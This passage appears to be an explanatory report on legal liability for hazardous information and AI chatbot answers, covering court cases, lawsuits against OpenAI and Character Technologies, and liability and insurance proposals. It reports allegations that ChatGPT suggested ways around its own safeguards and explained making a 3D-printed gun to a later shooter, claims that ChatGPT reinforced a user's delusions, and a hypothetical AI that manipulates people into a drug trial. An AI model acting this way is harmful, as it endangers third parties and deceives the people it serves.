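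Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by Common Dreams, objected that the country is "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction". Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for national security risks. The classified test the White House ordered in June was for hacking abilities, not biology.

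## Who has been held liable for dangerous instructions?

American courts have rarely made anyone pay damages for publishing instructions. Makers of faulty flight charts have lost lawsuits, and the publisher of a murder manual paid a large settlement, but people injured after following an ordinary book have nearly always lost in court. Victims of violence and their families are now suing AI companies. None of the AI lawsuits described below had produced a verdict by early December 2026.

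In the mushroom and flight chart cases, the information was wrong and injured the people who relied on it. These cases are an imperfect comparison because the usual fear about hazardous information is that a reader will use accurate information to harm someone else. But they contain much of the law on whether information can count as a product.

### Mushrooms and flight charts

In 1988 two mushroom enthusiasts picked and ate wild mushrooms after checking them against *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

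The readers who sued the publisher lost in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The court said that a book's paper and print may be a product, but its ideas and expression are not. It accepted strict liability for tires and insecticides, but thought that applying it to ideas would scare writers away from any subject on which a mistake could hurt someone. The readers proposed a narrower rule for books that teach a dangerous physical activity, but the court did not think anyone could reliably separate those books from other advice.

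The negligence claim failed because a publisher has no duty to check whether its books are accurate. Other courts had ruled the same way in cases about a nursing student who treated herself with a textbook remedy and a chemical explosion that happened when someone followed a metalworking book's instructions. The Ninth Circuit also refused to require a warning label, since a publisher would have to check the text to know what to warn about. But it noted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily. *Good Housekeeping* magazine had lost a case over a defective product because it had given the product its seal of approval.

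By contrast, courts in four cases between 1981 and 1985 had treated charts that guide pilots landing by instruments as products. Jeppesen & Company published such charts. Quimbee's case summary, *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, describes a Bonanza Airlines plane that crashed on its approach to Las Vegas while using one of them, killing everyone on board. Another chart, which left out the highest ground near the landing site, led to *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (1985), one of the four cases. The California Court of Appeal thought a court should ask whether the reasons for strict liability apply, instead of relying on a dictionary definition of "product".

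The Ninth Circuit reconciled the two lines of cases by comparing a chart to a compass, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. It suggested that software that fails to work as designed might also be a product. The distinction is slight, because a reader who compares a mushroom with its description is using the book much as a pilot uses a chart.

The two companies' roles may explain the results better. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), Jeppesen objected to being blamed for accurately republishing a government landing procedure. The court answered that Jeppesen had converted the government's text into a graphic and represented that the chart contained all the necessary information. Jeppesen could also detect errors and ask for corrections. Putnam had only distributed someone else's book. An AI developer whose model turns public text into a new, customised answer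 is closer to Jeppesen than to Putnam, at least when the answer is wrong.

### The murder manual

In 1993 James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her disabled eight-year-old son Trevor, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Horn's ex-husband had hired Perry, expecting to inherit $2 million that Trevor had received for earlier injuries. Perry owned a copy of *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, which Paladin Press had published in 1983. According to *Hit Man Manual*, a Middle Tennessee State University encyclopedia entry, Perry followed the book's instructions for choosing a weapon, making a silencer and disposing of the bodies.

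The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin argued that the First Amendment protected the book whatever its purpose. It moved for a quick ruling on that point and, for that motion only, conceded that it "intended and had knowledge that" criminals would use the book to plan and carry out murder for hire (quoted in Taylor, *A Constitutional Suicide Pact?*).

The trial judge dismissed the case. He relied on *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected people who advocate breaking the law, unless they are trying to incite imminent crime and are likely to succeed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court reversed the dismissal. Judge Michael Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* did not protect *Hit Man* because the book gave instructions for committing a crime rather than arguments in favour of crime. Another appeals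 court had already rejected a First Amendment defence from a publisher of instructions for making illegal drugs.

In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, Luttig wrote that the First Amendment might sometimes prevent liability based on "mere foreseeability or knowledge" that someone could misuse information (edited opinion in Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013). That limit, which matters for AI, would not protect a publisher whose purpose was to help criminals. He used the same distinction to reassure film-makers and broadcasters, who do not intend to assist a viewer who copies a crime.

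Paladin's concession made the families' case much easier. In 2001 the victims of an attempted contract killing sued Paladin in Oregon, and the court allowed their claims even without such a concession, because the book's content and marketing made its purpose clear enough.

Paladin settled the Maryland case in May 1999, just before the trial. Publishers Weekly's *Paladin Press Pays Millions to Settle Hit Man Case* (1999) put the rumoured sum at around $5 million and reported that Paladin blamed its insurer for refusing to risk a jury trial. The magazine said this was apparently the first time an American publisher had been liable for a reader's crime. Paladin was liable only in the sense that someone paid, because both lawsuits settled and no jury decided whether it had aided a murder. Paladin also agreed to stop selling the book, though used copies stayed in circulation.

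### Bomb-making instructions and criminal intent

In 1999 Congress passed a criminal law against teaching people to make weapons, now section 842(p) of title 18 of the US Code. It covers explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, including biological weapons. Teaching someone to make or use them, or distributing information about how to do so, is a crime in two situations:

- The teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence.
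- The teacher gives it to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. A chemistry lecturer who explains why some compounds explode commits no crime without the required intent or knowledge, even if a student later builds a bomb.

The law is hard to apply to AI. A user might describe a planned attack to a chatbot and then ask it for instructions, but the company's employees would usually know nothing about the conversation, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that anyone there had the knowledge the law requires. The case would be stronger if employees had read the conversation, believed the threat, and kept providing the service.

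Eugene Volokh, a First Amendment scholar, discusses this kind of "crime-facilitating" speech, meaning accurate information that some readers can use to commit crimes. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, calls its constitutional status "a difficult and unresolved question". He expects AI companies to be treated much like ordinary publishers, with the outcome depending on the required level of fault:

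| Fault the law requires | Volokh's view of an AI company's position |
|---|---|
| Purpose | No liability, unless the employees responsible for the software deliberately sought to promote such crimes |
| Knowledge | Liability is possible, if courts impose it on ordinary publishers |
| Negligence | Liability is unlikely, because courts have doubted such claims when a third party does the harm |

Volokh is more open to liability for false information. Once someone tells a company that its model keeps producing a particular falsehood, the company knows about the problem and could be liable if it takes no reasonable steps to stop it. He suggests that this could apply to dangerous medical errors as well as libel. The same rule would be harder to apply to accurate instructions, because thousands of customers may have a legitimate use for them, while a company has no good reason to keep a false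 statement.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The best-known early ruling about a chatbot concerned a suicide, not instructions for hurting other people. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her teenage son killed himself. He had become obsessed with a chatbot that played Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. Courthouse News reports that Garcia also sued the company's founders and Google, a major investor, and that her claims included wrongful death, negligence and product liability.

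The company relied on earlier cases in which families blamed suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. She let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expression in it.

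Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused the death. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury tested the allegations and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Other lawyers and judges have seen the speech question differently. *AI, Free Speech, and Duty* criticised the ruling on the grounds that, if chatbot output were not speech, Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor, which Bambauer thought plainly unconstitutional. Mondaq's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment* contrasts Conway's scepticism with a Georgia judge's approach in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a libel case from the same year. Conway's ruling was a trial judge's preliminary decision and does not bind judges elsewhere.

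### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. A wounded survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another federal lawsuit against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

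OpenAI's public defence is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were available from public sources. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company also asked a judge to dismiss one of the cases, arguing that it could not have foreseen the attack or known what the gunman planned, and that it had no duty to warn anyone. The widow replied in October that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. These are the parties' arguments, not findings about what ChatGPT did.

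The argument that the facts were public helps OpenAI most on causation, because a gunman who could have found the same answer with a quick search may not have needed ChatGPT. It is weaker against the claim that OpenAI should have noticed a dangerous pattern across his questions. It also resembles Jeppesen's failed argument that the government had supplied the landing procedure, though that case was about charts that were unsafe for pilots, not accurate facts that a criminal misused.

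Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 using a different theory. The state accuses the company of deceptively marketing ChatGPT as safe when it had, among other things, helped users plan killings, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). This consumer-protection claim concerns what OpenAI told its customers, so it may avoid some of the difficulty of blaming the company for a gunman's decision. In the only ruling reported so far, which was procedural, a federal judge returned the case to state court in September, according to Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026).

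### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured 27 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI has confirmed that it removed one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025 for breaking its rules and that a second account stayed active, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

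*OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI flagged the first account after Van Rootselaar repeatedly described gun violence. The newspaper also reported that employees discussed calling the police but decided against it.

Victims, their families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI and Altman in California. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses brought 30 new cases in September after mediation failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the victims and families accuse the company of negligence and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' legal arguments and their account of the conversations.

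| Issue | Allegation | OpenAI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answers | It engaged with her violent fantasies. *Mother Jones* reported that it also suggested ways around its safeguards and explained how to make a 3D-printed gun | The plaintiffs quote selectively. ChatGPT turned her down over 1,800 times and suggested professional help on over 500 occasions |
| Updates in autumn 2025 | They made violent content easier for her to get | She complained about the new version and said she would use another AI tool. Her use then fell by more than 90% |
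| Failure to call the police | OpenAI had already flagged her account as dangerous | The law did not require it to warn anyone |

OpenAI also argues that the cases belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September, and news reports on 7 and 8 December mention no decision on them.

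In the main ruling so far, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered OpenAI to make the conversations public with only narrow redactions. OpenAI had cited privacy, the police investigation and a federal law on stored communications as reasons to keep them sealed. Corley said no Canadian authority had asked her to seal the material.

The judge did allow some hazardous information to stay secret. According to Faisal (2026), in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, the redactions cover tactical advice and working guidance on making weapons or explosives, and the plaintiffs themselves had asked for them. Unlike the editors of the hydrogen bomb article, who refused a similar compromise, the Tumbler Ridge families can make their argument without publishing the instructions.

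### Is an answer a product or speech?

*Winter* could matter directly in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the Ninth Circuit was applying California law and Corley's court has to follow its decisions. If California law governs the dispute, OpenAI can argue that a complaint about what ChatGPT told someone concerns ideas and expression, which the Ninth Circuit refused to treat as a product.

The families have at least two replies. First, Putnam did not write the mushroom guide, but OpenAI built the system that composed the answers, so it is closer to an author than a distributor. Second, the families can follow Conway's distinction and focus on how the service works. A system that lets a banned user return through a second account may be badly designed regardless of its answers. But the more a claim depends on ChatGPT's particular words, the harder it is to separate the design from the speech.

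Accurate instructions raise another problem for product liability. A flight chart that omits a mountain is defective because it fails to serve its purpose, while a weapon recipe that works has no defect of that kind. Plaintiffs therefore have to argue that the model should have refused. A jury would need a standard for which requests a reasonable company blocks, and would have to consider the harmless requests that a stricter system would also block.

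### Does Section 230 protect AI companies?

Section 230, a US law from 1996, bars courts from treating websites as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts bomb-making instructions on a forum, victims generally can't sue the forum as though it had written the post.

Volokh thinks this protection does not cover answers a model composes, because the law allows a claim against anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information. Models learn from other people's writing, as human authors do. Volokh points out that a blogger who assembled a libel by copying individual words from different web pages would still have created it.

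The boundary is less clear when a chatbot reproduces a web page word for word, because Section 230 has protected people who copy other people's online material into their own posts. This somewhat complicates OpenAI's defence that its answers were public. The company has a better claim to Section 230 the more closely an answer copies a source, but a summary fitted to a user's question gives them something the source did not contain. Courts have had few chances to decide where the boundary lies.

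### How much fault must a plaintiff prove?

The *Hit Man* lawsuit is hard to use as a model for the Tumbler Ridge families' aiding-and-abetting claim. Paladin conceded that it wanted to help murderers, although it knew nothing about Perry. OpenAI had flagged Van Rootselaar individually, but flagging and banning her account is evidence that it did not want to help her. The Oregon court inferred a criminal purpose from *Hit Man*'s content and marketing, but a court could hardly do the same for a general-purpose chatbot, which has so many lawful uses.

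Negligence fits the allegations better because it doesn't require a criminal purpose. Courts have usually rejected such claims against publishers, but in 1975 California's highest court upheld a jury verdict against a radio station. The station had held a contest in which listeners raced to find a travelling disc jockey, and it broadcast updates on his location. Two teenagers who were speeding after him caused a fatal crash. In *Winter*, the Ninth Circuit distinguished that case because the live broadcasts had intensified the race. A chatbot that encourages one person over many conversations is arguably more like the radio station than a book is, though a chatbot that answers a single factual question is not.

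That comparison may matter in two lawsuits over the death of Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself. The plaintiffs in both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. In April 2026, a judge refused OpenAI's request to halt the federal case while the state case continued, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports. The judge noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that the risk to other people may differ from the risk of self-harm.

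The failure to call the police is a separate issue because it concerns what OpenAI did with information it already had. People ordinarily have no legal duty to protect strangers from a criminal. California made an exception for psychotherapists in 1976, and OpenAI says its relationship with users does not create a similar duty to warn. A therapist knows the patient and usually hears a threat in person, while an AI company has to pick out real threats from a vast number of violent stories, jokes and fantasies. If it reported every suspicious conversation to the police, most of the people involved would probably be harmless. But the employees who reportedly discussed Van Rootselaar were considering a single account, which the company had already judged serious enough to ban.

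A rule based only on actual knowledge would also give companies a reason not to monitor their users, because a company that kept no records could say it knew nothing. OpenAI is facing this particular claim partly because its monitoring found something.

### Did the answer cause the harm?

Plaintiffs who show that a company was careless must also prove that its carelessness caused the harm. In another lawsuit, over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had told him more than 100 times to seek help.

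If ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar 1,800 times, its safeguards often worked, but one useful answer could still have mattered. The refusals might also help the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI's systems had plenty of evidence about her. If her use really fell by 90% in the months before the attack, that weakens the claim that ChatGPT was essential to it, though she might have started planning earlier.

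The claim about the police depends on a longer chain of events. OpenAI removed the first account about eight months before the shooting. The plaintiffs would have to show that a report would probably have led the police to act, and that doing so would probably have prevented the attack.

Chat logs make some of this easier to investigate than it was with *Hit Man*. A book leaves no record of which pages its owner read, but investigators can learn from a chat log that an attacker was stuck on a problem, what the model answered and when. They still can't tell from the log what the attacker would have found elsewhere if the model had refused.

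Causation could be even harder to prove for a biological attack. Civil plaintiffs normally have to show that their claim is more likely true than not. Suppose that 10 of 100 would-be attackers would succeed without AI and 14 would succeed with it. AI would be responsible for four of the 14 successes, or about 29%. Without better evidence about a particular attack, its victims could not show that it would probably have failed without AI.

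In general, if AI multiplies the success rate by R and never makes anyone fail who would otherwise have succeeded, the share of successes that it causes is

1 − 1/R

This share exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate of R for laboratory tasks was 1.4, which gives the 29% in the example. The top of their plausible range, 2.62, gives 62%. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 4.16 for computer-based problems would give 76%, but it doesn't cover laboratory work.

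A court that relied on such averages alone would not order the developer to pay for any of the 14 attacks, even though AI had caused four of them. If R were 4, there would be 40 successful attacks, and the developer could be liable for all of them, including the ten that would have happened without AI.

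## What would liability for hazardous AI answers look like?

Victims of a hazardous AI answer currently have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused their injury. Even if they win, a developer that caused a disaster may not have enough money to pay them. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to address these problems, and most of the proposals would also change what developers let their models answer.

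### How far the threat of damages can deter

Suppose a disaster does harm worth H, the developer responsible has assets worth A, and q is the chance that a court will hold it liable. For each such disaster, the developer can expect to pay

q × min(H, A)

The term min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm H and the developer's assets A, because nobody can collect more than the developer owns. In a hypothetical disaster that costs $1 trillion, a developer with $200 billion in assets and a 50% chance of being held liable would expect to pay $100 billion, a tenth of the harm.

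That shortfall reduces what the developer will spend on safety. Suppose a better safeguard would cut the yearly chance of this disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $1 billion a year to the public but only $100 million a year to the developer, so the developer would turn it down at $300 million a year. Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, a disaster ten times as large costs the developer nothing extra.

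An article in Lawfare, which covers national security law, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, so the invented $1 trillion is not extreme. For a biological attack, q could also be far below one half, because it would be hard to prove that an AI answer made the difference. The formula leaves out a company's reputation and its managers' consciences, which also encourage caution but don't depend on which liability rule a legislature chooses.

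### Negligence with a set standard of care

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence claims against AI companies will usually fail. He expects a company that does the standard training and testing before a release to avoid liability if someone later jailbreaks the model, even if its engineers knew the guardrails were unlikely to hold. In car accident cases, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Weil thinks they would be just as reluctant to ask whether a company should have released a model at all.

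A legislature or regulator could make these cases easier by setting the standard in advance. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) suggests judging an AI company by whether it designed its system using standard practices for reducing the risk, rather than by anyone's intent. Companies that followed agreed best practices would get a safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits. The proposal is about false statements such as libel, so it would need some adapting to cover accurate instructions.

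Victims would also need evidence of what the company did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to assign liability properly. They propose documentation requirements modelled on those for nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare.

The hard part of applying liability to hazardous information is deciding how much a reasonable company would block. An American test, from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, treats a defendant as careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The cost of a stricter classifier includes the harm to users whose harmless requests it blocks. In the earlier hypothetical example, a very broad block stopped four more dangerous requests a month but also blocked 8.9 million harmless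 ones. If each blocked harmless request cost its user just $1, leaving out the broad block would be careless only if the four dangerous requests could be expected to do more than $8.9 million of harm in total, or about $2.2 million each.

A developer facing this rule has good reason to meet the standard but little reason to exceed it, which is a serious weakness while nobody knows which safeguards work. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practices and this materially contributed to the harm. Weil objects that the same letter described those practices as still "the subject of original scientific research", so a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model.

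### Strict liability

Strict liability would raise q because victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil wants them to apply it to the development of the most advanced AI too. Companies know more about their own models than regulators do, so Weil would rather make companies pay for the harm and let them work out how to prevent it. A company that was unsure about a model might then wait for better safety methods before releasing it.

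The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has turned the idea into a model bill for US states in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill would make developers strictly liable when a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did at least $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could sue any developer involved in making the model for the full amount, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves.

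Two of the bill's provisions would affect the biology safeguards. The first would keep a company that releases a model's weights liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. That would give open-weight developers a strong reason to test what their models can do once users have removed the refusals. It might have little effect on a Chinese developer such as DeepSeek. Weil concedes that judgments are hard to enforce against a company with few assets in the country where the injuries happen. The second provision would void contracts that make other parties reimburse the developer. OpenAI's terms for vetted biology customers include such a clause. Without it, a university would have less to fear from one rogue researcher, but less financial reason to supervise its staff.

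The comparison with dynamite is imperfect because the blaster sets off the explosion, whereas an AI company whose answer helps a poisoner is more like the firm that sold the dynamite. Gun makers are a closer comparison, and since 2005 Congress has protected them from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. Weil points out that AI developers can build safeguards against misuse, whereas nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder. That argument is fair for requests for help with an obvious crime, but much weaker for dual-use biology, where a vaccine technician and an attacker may need the same answer.

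Bills described as strict liability don't always cover misuse. Rhode Island's H 8052, introduced in February 2026 as *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers pay "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if the user neither intended the harmful conduct nor caused it through negligence. It would cover someone injured by an AI agent that broke the law without being told to, but not the victims of a person who asked for a poison recipe and used it. A New York bill, A8833, would make developers strictly liable for certain injuries to people who weren't using the model. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists it as in committee since January 2026.

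Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem of causation. In the earlier example, AI caused four of 14 successful attacks, or about 29%, so no single victim could show that it probably caused theirs. A legislature could let every victim recover 29% of their losses, and the developer would then pay the equivalent of the losses from four attacks. California's highest court did something similar in 1980, when it let people harmed by the pregnancy drug DES recover from manufacturers according to each company's market share. For AI, the calculation would depend on an estimate of uplift, and the existing estimates have very wide margins of error.

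### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

None of this helps when the harm is larger than the developer's assets. In the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil said that liability insurance tends to top out at around $10 billion. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to bring a lawsuit.

Weil proposes charging for these risks when a smaller accident reveals them. The victims would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages for the much greater harm that could have happened. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects. The harm is limited, but it shows that the company released a system that would deceive people. For hazardous information, a comparable case might be a poisoner who used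 a model's answer to hurt five people with a method that could have killed thousands.

In the interview, Weil imagined a system that had one chance in 10,000 of killing a million people and one in a million of wiping out humanity. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, the total comes to about $81 billion. Weil would spread that sum over all the smaller cases that victims could realistically bring.

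The method therefore needs many near misses. Weil calculates that if 1,000 of them happen for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If the largest insurable loss is $10 billion, they can cover up to $10 trillion, which is still less than the estimated cost of the pandemic to the United States. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, they can cover up to $100 billion.

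Biology may not produce many small accidents that lead to lawsuits. A plot that the police stop, or that fails because the attacker can't grow the virus, leaves no injured person who could sue. Weil also accepts that companies might prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. A developer could block crude poison recipes, which lead to lawsuits, but fail to block subtler help that a trained scientist might use. To discourage this, Weil would award large punitive damages only where the measures that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the large risk.

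American law would have to change a good deal. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil's summary of his law review article, explains that courts now award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and that no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. The Constitution also limits how large they can be compared with ordinary damages. Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that accidents which reliably indicate a larger risk may be hard to find, and that the awards would be a "very oblique and noisy signal" of what companies should fix. Weil replies to the worry about noise that juries don't need to be precise, because companies will take the right amount of care if awards match the risk on average.

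### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear model

The United States has dealt with uninsurable accidents before. Private insurers would not fully cover the first nuclear power stations, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Each plant's operator now buys as much private insurance as the market will provide, about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all reactors contribute to a shared fund. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that.

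*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. The developer's liability would be strict, capped, and exclusive, meaning that victims could sue only the developer and not its suppliers or business customers. The cap and the exclusivity are meant to make the risk insurable at an affordable price. The paper points out that a company's own assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap need not make developers more careless.

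Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, insurance costs the developer a premium every year, whether or not anything goes wrong. An insurer that sees weak safeguards can charge more or refuse to sell a policy. If the law required insurance before release, a refusal would block the model's release. Compulsory insurance is therefore partly a form of licensing, with an insurer in place of L'Estrange. An insurer at least has a financial reason to avoid both kinds of error, since it loses a customer if it is too strict and pays claims if it is too lax. Weil supports compulsory insurance because it gives a say to someone more cautious than the developer.

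But the insurer has to be able to price the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far, but describes catastrophes as "another story". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the government license independent organisations to check AI systems, so that insurers don't have to rely on guesswork. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Investigators might never learn that an attacker had used a chatbot, whereas a radioactive leak is easy to recognise.

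Several proposals would add money on top of private insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests a non-profit insurer owned by the AI companies, similar to what nuclear operators already have, and bonds that would pass some of the risk to investors. The Lawfare article would make all the leading companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible one could not pay. If five companies had $200 billion each, together they could cover the $1 trillion disaster in the hypothetical. But the company that caused it would still lose no more than its own $200 billion, so any extra deterrence would have to come from the other four, which would have a strong reason to monitor it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge each company according to its risk.

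Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because a liability cap makes sense mainly as a way to compensate victims. Engineers know how to run a reactor safely, and regulators can make operators do it, so nuclear liability doesn't have to prevent accidents on its own. In PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, Weil warns that if the government covered the largest AI risks without comparable regulation, it would be "giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". The nuclear record can't settle the argument, because the pools paid only about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a tiny sum compared with the disasters these AI proposals are meant for.

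### Pricing the risk in advance

*Beyond Risk-Benefit Analysis*, a 2016 paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, proposes a way to price the risk of dangerous virus research, with almost no role for lawsuits. They were responding to the dispute over experiments like the bird flu studies of 2011. Experts had quantified the risks of such work but not its benefits, so the two were very difficult to compare. They suggested estimating only the risk, converting it into a sum of money and adding it to the cost of the research. The estimate could come from an official assessment or from the price of compulsory liability insurance. A funder would then support an experiment only if it still seemed worth the higher cost, and scientists would have a reason to choose safer methods.

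The same calculation would work for AI answers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that letting the public ask about an area of virology raised the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in 10,000. The developer would pay $100 million a year to offer those answers to everyone. If vetting customers cut the added risk to one in a million, the developer could offer the same answers to vetted laboratories for $1 million a year. Neither q nor A matters here, because the developer pays before any harm happens.

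The method depends on the estimate of risk, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also suits public research funders better than AI companies, because a funder is supposed to consider everyone who benefits from a discovery, while a company mostly considers its own revenue. The same price could therefore lead a company to withhold answers whose benefit to the public would justify the risk.

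### The Illinois bills

In early 2026 two AI companies backed competing bills in Illinois. The state passed neither and adopted SB 315 instead. IAPP's *Notable AI privacy bills hit finish line* reports that both companies supported SB 315.

| | SB 3444 | SB 3261 | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the companies | OpenAI for, Anthropic against | Anthropic for | Both for |
| Main effect | Shields developers from liability for "critical harms" | Requires safety plans, incident reports and yearly audits, and covers harm to children | Requires safety frameworks, incident reports and yearly audits |
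| Size of disaster covered | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in property damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as SB 3261 |
| Victims' right to sue | Removes many claims | Creates no new right | Creates no new right, keeps existing ones |
| Largest penalty per violation | None specified | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
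| Status | Returned to committee on 22 May 2026 | Still in committee at last listing, in May 2026 | Signed in July 2026, in force from January 2027 |

Under SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a qualifying developer would be liable for a critical harm only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This protection expressly covered biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each model, and follow the protocol before releasing the model. The bill set no standard for the protocol's quality. A developer could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety rules for advanced models or by letting a federal agency test its models.

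Under the shield, a company that carelessly helped a poisoner kill five people could still have been sued for negligence, but it would have owed nothing for the same carelessness if the poisoner had killed 100. In the deterrence formula, q would have fallen almost to zero for the disasters already too large for the company to pay for.

OpenAI said Illinois bill SB3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anat Lior, an expert on AI liability at Drexel University, told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove and that the bill set the bar "very low". The bill's sponsor, Senator Bill Cunningham, said in April that the final version was unlikely to include sweeping relief. The Senate sent the bill back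 to its Assignments committee without a vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's page on it, so there was no final version.

SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would let only the attorney general seek penalties, and only for violations of the bill's own rules. It would give injured families no new claim, so Munis overstates the bill in reporting that it would hold developers liable when a model injured a child or caused severe emotional distress. The choice in Illinois was between removing existing grounds for lawsuits and leaving them alone while adding disclosure rules. FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes on the bill, and the last action it records is a deadline extension on 15 May.

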